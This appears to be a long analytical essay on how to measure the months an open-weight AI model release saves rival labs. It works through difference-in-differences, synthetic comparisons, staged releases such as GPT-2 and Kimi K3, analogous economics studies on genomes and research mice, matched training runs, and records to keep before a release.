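Every lab gets access to published weights on the same day, so the only labs available for comparison are those that chose not to use them. Their reasons for that choice probably affect their progress too.

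Interconnected, a newsletter whose writer visited most of China's leading labs in 2026, divides them into two groups. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are short of good training data, and some distil American models to make up for it. Labs inside large companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed, can use data from their parent companies' other businesses.

The same shortage could lead independent labs to rely more on open weights. If Moonshot used a release, Qwen didn't, and both improved at the same rate, comparing them would show no effect from the release, even though Moonshot might have fallen well behind Qwen without it.

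Labs that don't use a release can still learn from those that do by reading their papers, hiring their staff and copying their products. They may also have had similar help from a closed model. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the government was finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones. If Bessent is right, a lab that ignored an open release may be a poor guide to progress without American help.

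### Difference-in-differences with two labs

The standard way to use an imperfect comparison is difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in another lab's pace after the release from the change in one lab's pace over the same period. This removes any fixed difference between the labs and the effect of anything that speeds up both by the same amount.

In this hypothetical example, Lab A uses a release and Lab B doesn't. New chips arrive at the same time as the release and add two points to each lab's yearly progress on a benchmark index.

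| | Points gained in the year before | Points gained in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 12 | 20 | +8 |
| Lab B, if it learns nothing from Lab A | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Lab B, if it learns from Lab A | 10 | 15 | +5 |

If Lab B learns nothing from Lab A, the estimated effect of the release is 8 − 2 = 6 points. Lab A gained 20 points in 12 months, so it would have gained 14 without the release. At that pace, gaining 20 points would have taken 17.1 months, so the release saved Lab A 5.1 months.

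If Lab B picks up some of Lab A's methods from papers and former employees, and gains three more points as a result, the estimated effect falls to 8 − 5 = 3 points and the estimated saving to 2.1 months. The release actually saved Lab A 5.1 months, so the spillover makes the estimate three months too low. The calculation also leaves out the three months the release saved Lab B, because it treats Lab B as unaffected.

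Competition can cause the opposite error. If Lab A hired away some of Lab B's best researchers and Lab B gained only ten points in the second year, the estimated saving would be eight months.

If spillovers could only have helped the comparison lab, the analyst can report the estimated saving as a minimum. The analyst can also repeat the calculation with labs less closely linked to the users, for example by shared staff or frequent citations. If the estimated saving grows as the links weaken, spillovers probably lowered the original estimate. But the more distant labs may also differ in other ways, such as their access to chips.

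Even without spillover, the method assumes that both labs' pace would have changed by the same amount if there had been no release. Similar progress in earlier years makes this more plausible but can't prove it.

### Building a comparison from several labs

When no single lab resembles the rival, the analyst can build a synthetic comparison, which is a weighted average of several labs' scores. The weights are chosen so that the average follows the rival's scores before the release. After the release, the average shows what the rival's scores might have been without the release.

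| | 12 months before | 6 months before | Release date | 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 100 | 106 | 114 | 128 |
| Lab X | 104 | 112 | 122 | 132 |
| Lab Y | 96 | 100 | 106 | 112 |
| Half Lab X, half Lab Y | 100 | 106 | 114 | 122 |

In this example, an equally weighted average of Labs X and Y matches the rival exactly until the release. Six months later, the rival is six points ahead of the average. The average gained eight points in those six months, so the estimated saving is 4.5 months, the extra time it would need at the same pace to reach the rival's score of 128.

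An exact match on three scores is weak evidence because it could easily be luck. Real data don't offer much more, since two years of history at Moonshot's usual pace of releases gives only about four scores. Many different sets of weights on ten other labs could fit those four scores and give different estimates.

The analyst can test the method by applying it to each comparison lab in turn, as if that lab had used the release. If these labs show gaps as large as the rival's, the rival's gap is weak evidence that the release helped. With nine comparison labs, even the strongest possible result, in which the rival has the largest gap of the ten labs, would happen by chance one time in ten.

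Averaging over several labs also doesn't remove a spillover that reached all of them. If two open models came out in the same month, the estimate covers their combined effect. The analyst can't simply split it between them, because the months saved by each release alone don't sum to the months saved by both.

### Comparing technical areas within one lab

Some releases should help with one kind of work and not another. An open-weight coding model might speed up a rival's work on coding agents without affecting its work on speech recognition. The analyst can then use difference-in-differences on the two areas within the same lab. This controls for the lab's management, and for changes in its budget or chip supply that affect both areas equally.

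The comparison fails if the lab moves people between the areas. Suppose the coding model frees ten engineers, who then join the speech team. Speech recognition improves faster too, so the estimated effect on coding is too small. If the lab instead takes ten engineers off the speech team to work with the new model, speech recognition improves more slowly and the estimate is too large.

General-purpose models are hard to study this way because they help with almost everything a lab does, which leaves little unaffected work for comparison. The design suits specialised releases better. For AlphaFold 2, an analyst could compare a company's progress on problems that depend on protein structures with its progress on other biology.

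### Staged and delayed releases

When a developer releases a model in stages, rivals know about the model before they can use all of it. Their work during that period can show how they progress without the release, provided that the developer didn't choose the dates in response to their progress and that they didn't put off their own work to wait for the next stage.

Three real cases look promising. The delays for GPT-2 and Kimi K3 come from Commey.

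| Model | What the developer delayed | Length of delay | What the delay can help to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weights of the largest version | 264 days | Effect of weights |
| Kimi K3 | Weights, after hosted access had begun | 11 days | Effect of weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted access for most users | About nine weeks, until a similar model opened to the public | Effect of hosted access |

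OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released the smallest version immediately. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

If those groups' models were as good as the largest GPT-2, publishing its weights in February would have saved them at most six months, minus their absorption time. By November, the weights would have saved them nothing. This comparison includes only groups that succeeded and that OpenAI knew about, so they were probably faster than most.

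In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience in language modelling also replicated the largest version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released it. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. But the students adapted code from Grover, a similar model from another lab, and used a text encoder that OpenAI had published with the smaller versions of GPT-2. Their replication therefore shows how quickly a small team could match the largest version once the smaller ones were public. It would probably have taken longer if OpenAI had published nothing.

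Other developers also adjusted their releases to OpenAI's. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover took similar staged approaches, and AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that it was equivalent in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. If OpenAI had published everything in February, these developers might have published their larger models sooner, so staging may have delayed substitutes for GPT-2 as well as access to GPT-2 itself.

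OpenAI chose its release dates partly based on how much the model would add. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish. If a developer waits to release a model until it seems to add little, its releases will look less valuable than they would if the dates were random.

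Kimi K3 is a cleaner case in one respect, because Moonshot hosted the model for 11 days before publishing its weights. Any use that began only after the weights came out might have needed them. But 11 days is too short for most labs to finish a project, and a lab that expected the weights could have waited for them. Every lab also got the weights on the same day, so an analyst can't compare labs that got them earlier with labs that got them later. The case could help an analyst list what labs do with weights that they can't do with a hosted model, but it can't show how many months the weights saved.

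Anthropic never published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it limited hosted access to selected organisations, and in June it launched the similar Claude Fable 5 for general use. Comparing the selected organisations with others would be misleading, because Anthropic chose them.

A better comparison is between Chinese labs. Interconnected predicts that permanently ending distillation would temporarily set back some labs, especially independent ones. If so, restricting Mythos Preview should have slowed the independent labs Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax more than Qwen and Seed. But the restriction lasted only nine weeks before Fable 5 appeared, and labs may have kept distilling older Claude models throughout. Any slowdown would also be hard to distinguish from the normal gaps between releases. Even a clear result would measure only the effect of hosted access, and releasing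 weights might have a different effect.

### What other sciences have managed to measure

Economists who study research materials have faced the same problem. The most useful materials often end up where researchers can get them easily, so a simple comparison does not separate the value of access from the value of the material. Three studies found events that changed access for reasons unrelated to the materials' usefulness.

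Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centers, which store, check and distribute cells and microorganisms. Three specialised collections moved into the American Type Culture Collection, the largest such center, after their keepers lost funding or changed jobs. The moves were unrelated to how much researchers were using the materials.

Furman and Stern found 108 articles that described materials in these collections and matched each with another article in the same journal. They counted the yearly citations to both groups. After the moves, citations to the 108 articles rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model.

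In one of those models, articles linked to the collections attracted 112% more citations than the matched articles, apart from any effect of the move, and the move raised their citations by about another 70%. Comparing the two groups only after the move would have given a ratio of about 2.12 × 1.7 = 3.6, and the analyst might have wrongly attributed all of it to easier access.

An AI analyst could copy several of their checks. Citations had shown no clear upward trend in the nine years before the move, so the collections weren't already becoming more popular. Citations to the same scientists' related articles also rose afterwards, which suggests that researchers hadn't just switched from one material to another. For an AI release, the analyst would check whether labs' use of other open models fell when the new one came out.

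The citation boost also grew over time, from about 40% soon after the move to more than 125% ten years later. If the effect of open models grows in the same way, a study that ends a year after a release could miss most of it.

The economist Heidi Williams found a comparison in the race to sequence the human genome. In 2001 the company Celera disclosed a draft genome that included 1,682 genes the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research without paying, but companies needed a licence to sell anything based on it. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

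By 2009, 3% of Celera's genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of other genes sequenced in 2001. But scientists in the public project had started with genes of known medical value, so the genes left to Celera may have been less promising. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) therefore also compares Celera's genes with each other. The public project ended Celera's restrictions on 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers about a gene didn't predict the year its restrictions ended. Across several analyses, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%.

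One of those tests comes close to measuring months saved. Knowledge about the genes freed in 2003 seemed to stay about a year behind knowledge about those freed in 2002. The data were consistent with each extra year of restrictions permanently setting research back by a year, which would mean that freeing a gene a year earlier gave researchers a one-time head start of 12 months. The data don't rule out somewhat larger or smaller setbacks.

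Celera's genes were never secret, so the study measures the effect of removing restrictions. That is more like publishing the weights of a hosted model than publishing a model nobody could use before. Researchers knew the genes would be free by 2003, but Williams found no clear sign that they had held back papers until then, which offers some reassurance that waiting did not distort the comparison.

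The third study concerns genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled two methods of making them, called Cre-lox and Onco, and required researchers to buy costly licences and report to it every year. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements didn't cover mice made by a third method, known as knock-out, so those mice could serve as the comparison.

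*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) examined how easier access to research mice affected later work. The study linked 2,171 kinds of mice to the articles that first described them and followed later citations, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Williams reports that an earlier version found a 20–40% rise in citations for the affected mice compared with the others. The published version found that easier access brought in new researchers and more varied lines of work. An AI study that follows only established labs on existing benchmarks would miss such effects.

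### Why AI releases are harder to study

All three studies followed many separate items, each with its own record of citations or discoveries. An outside event changed access to some items but not to similar ones. Work on one gene or mouse probably had little effect on work on another.

An AI release is a single item. Its developer picks the date, every lab gets it at once, and the labs learn from and compete with each other. A rival may produce only two major models a year, so its progress is also harder to measure than it would be from a steady stream of papers.

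The effect sizes don't translate directly into months either, because most papers don't help develop a particular capability, while a few help a lot. A 30% increase in papers would let researchers do 13 months of work in 10 only if progress were proportional to the number of papers.

The nearest AI equivalent would be an event that changed access to dozens of models for reasons unrelated to their quality. For example, a company might go bankrupt and its new owner publish everything it had built. An analyst could then compare later work on those models with work on similar ones that stayed closed. This would show how much publication typically increases research on a model, but not how much time it saves a particular rival.

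### Matched training runs

An experimenter can create a true comparison by training the same small model twice, once with help from a released model and once without. Both runs should have the same architecture, original data and target score. The ratio of the computing power they need is the multiplier k, which the compute formula converts into months. Most existing distillation results don't isolate the effect of weights, so the experimenter should also include runs that use the best substitutes for the released model.

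Suppose a run with the released weights needs 240 GPU-hours to reach the target. The table shows what other runs might need and what the difference implies for a rival whose compute and efficiency both triple each year.

| What the rival would otherwise use | GPU-hours needed | k | Training date brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside model | 900 | 3.75 | 7.2 months |
| The best other open model | 360 | 1.5 | 2.2 months |
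| The same model, hosted | 300 | 1.25 | 1.2 months |

Detecting a small ratio requires many runs. If the compute needed varies by 20% between otherwise identical runs, and the experimenter does three of each kind, the standard error of the ratio is about 16%. A ratio of 1.25 would then be hard to distinguish from no effect.

The runs without the release can also benefit from it indirectly. Their training text from the web may include the released model's outputs, and the engineers may already have learned from its technical report. Using only data collected before the release excludes those outputs, but it doesn't remove anything the engineers learned.

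Even a perfect experiment leaves out the lab's choices and budget. A real lab might not use the release at all. If it does, it might spend the compute it saves on a larger model or on serving customers, or it might stop training its own models. The multiplier measured at small scale also may not hold for a training run thousands of times larger. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether k rises or falls with scale, but the analyst would still have to extrapolate.

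Assigning whole engineering teams at random would capture more of how people affect the time saved. An AI company could give 10 of 20 teams access to the release and record when each team builds a working product. The result would include the time teams spend learning to use the model, but not decisions that only the company's managers make. The company would also have to stop the two groups from sharing what they learn, or the spillover problem would return.

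### Records to keep before a release

Many of these designs fail because nobody recorded the right things in time. Commey calls for records made in advance of release decisions, of who gets access and of which substitutes are available. For estimating months saved, the most useful records would be:

- **The developer's reasons for choosing the date.** If it published because a rival was about to catch up, a comparison with other release dates will be biased.
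- **Everyone who had the weights early, and from when.** Otherwise an analyst may treat a lab as having no access when it was already using the model.
- **Regular scores for each major lab's best model.** These should start at least a year before the release and include areas that it shouldn't affect.
- **The substitutes available on the release date.** Their scores and hardware requirements matter because later versions may replace them.
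- **The rival's own plans.** Training schedules, chip orders and internal test results say more about T(without) than anything public. A rival is unlikely to publish them, but it might leave dated copies with an auditor for later study.
- **The planned analysis.** Choosing the comparison labs, the test and the time period in advance prevents an analyst from trying several and reporting the one with the most striking result.

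A developer that plans to widen access in stages could use a lottery to set the order. For example, 40 start-ups and university groups might apply for a model's weights, with 20 getting them in January and 20 in April. If the first group typically reached a given milestone in June and the second in August, getting the weights three months earlier saved two months.

The groups would have to agree not to share the weights, and a single leak could ruin the comparison. The developer would probably also not let its main rivals take part, so the result would apply mostly to smaller developers.
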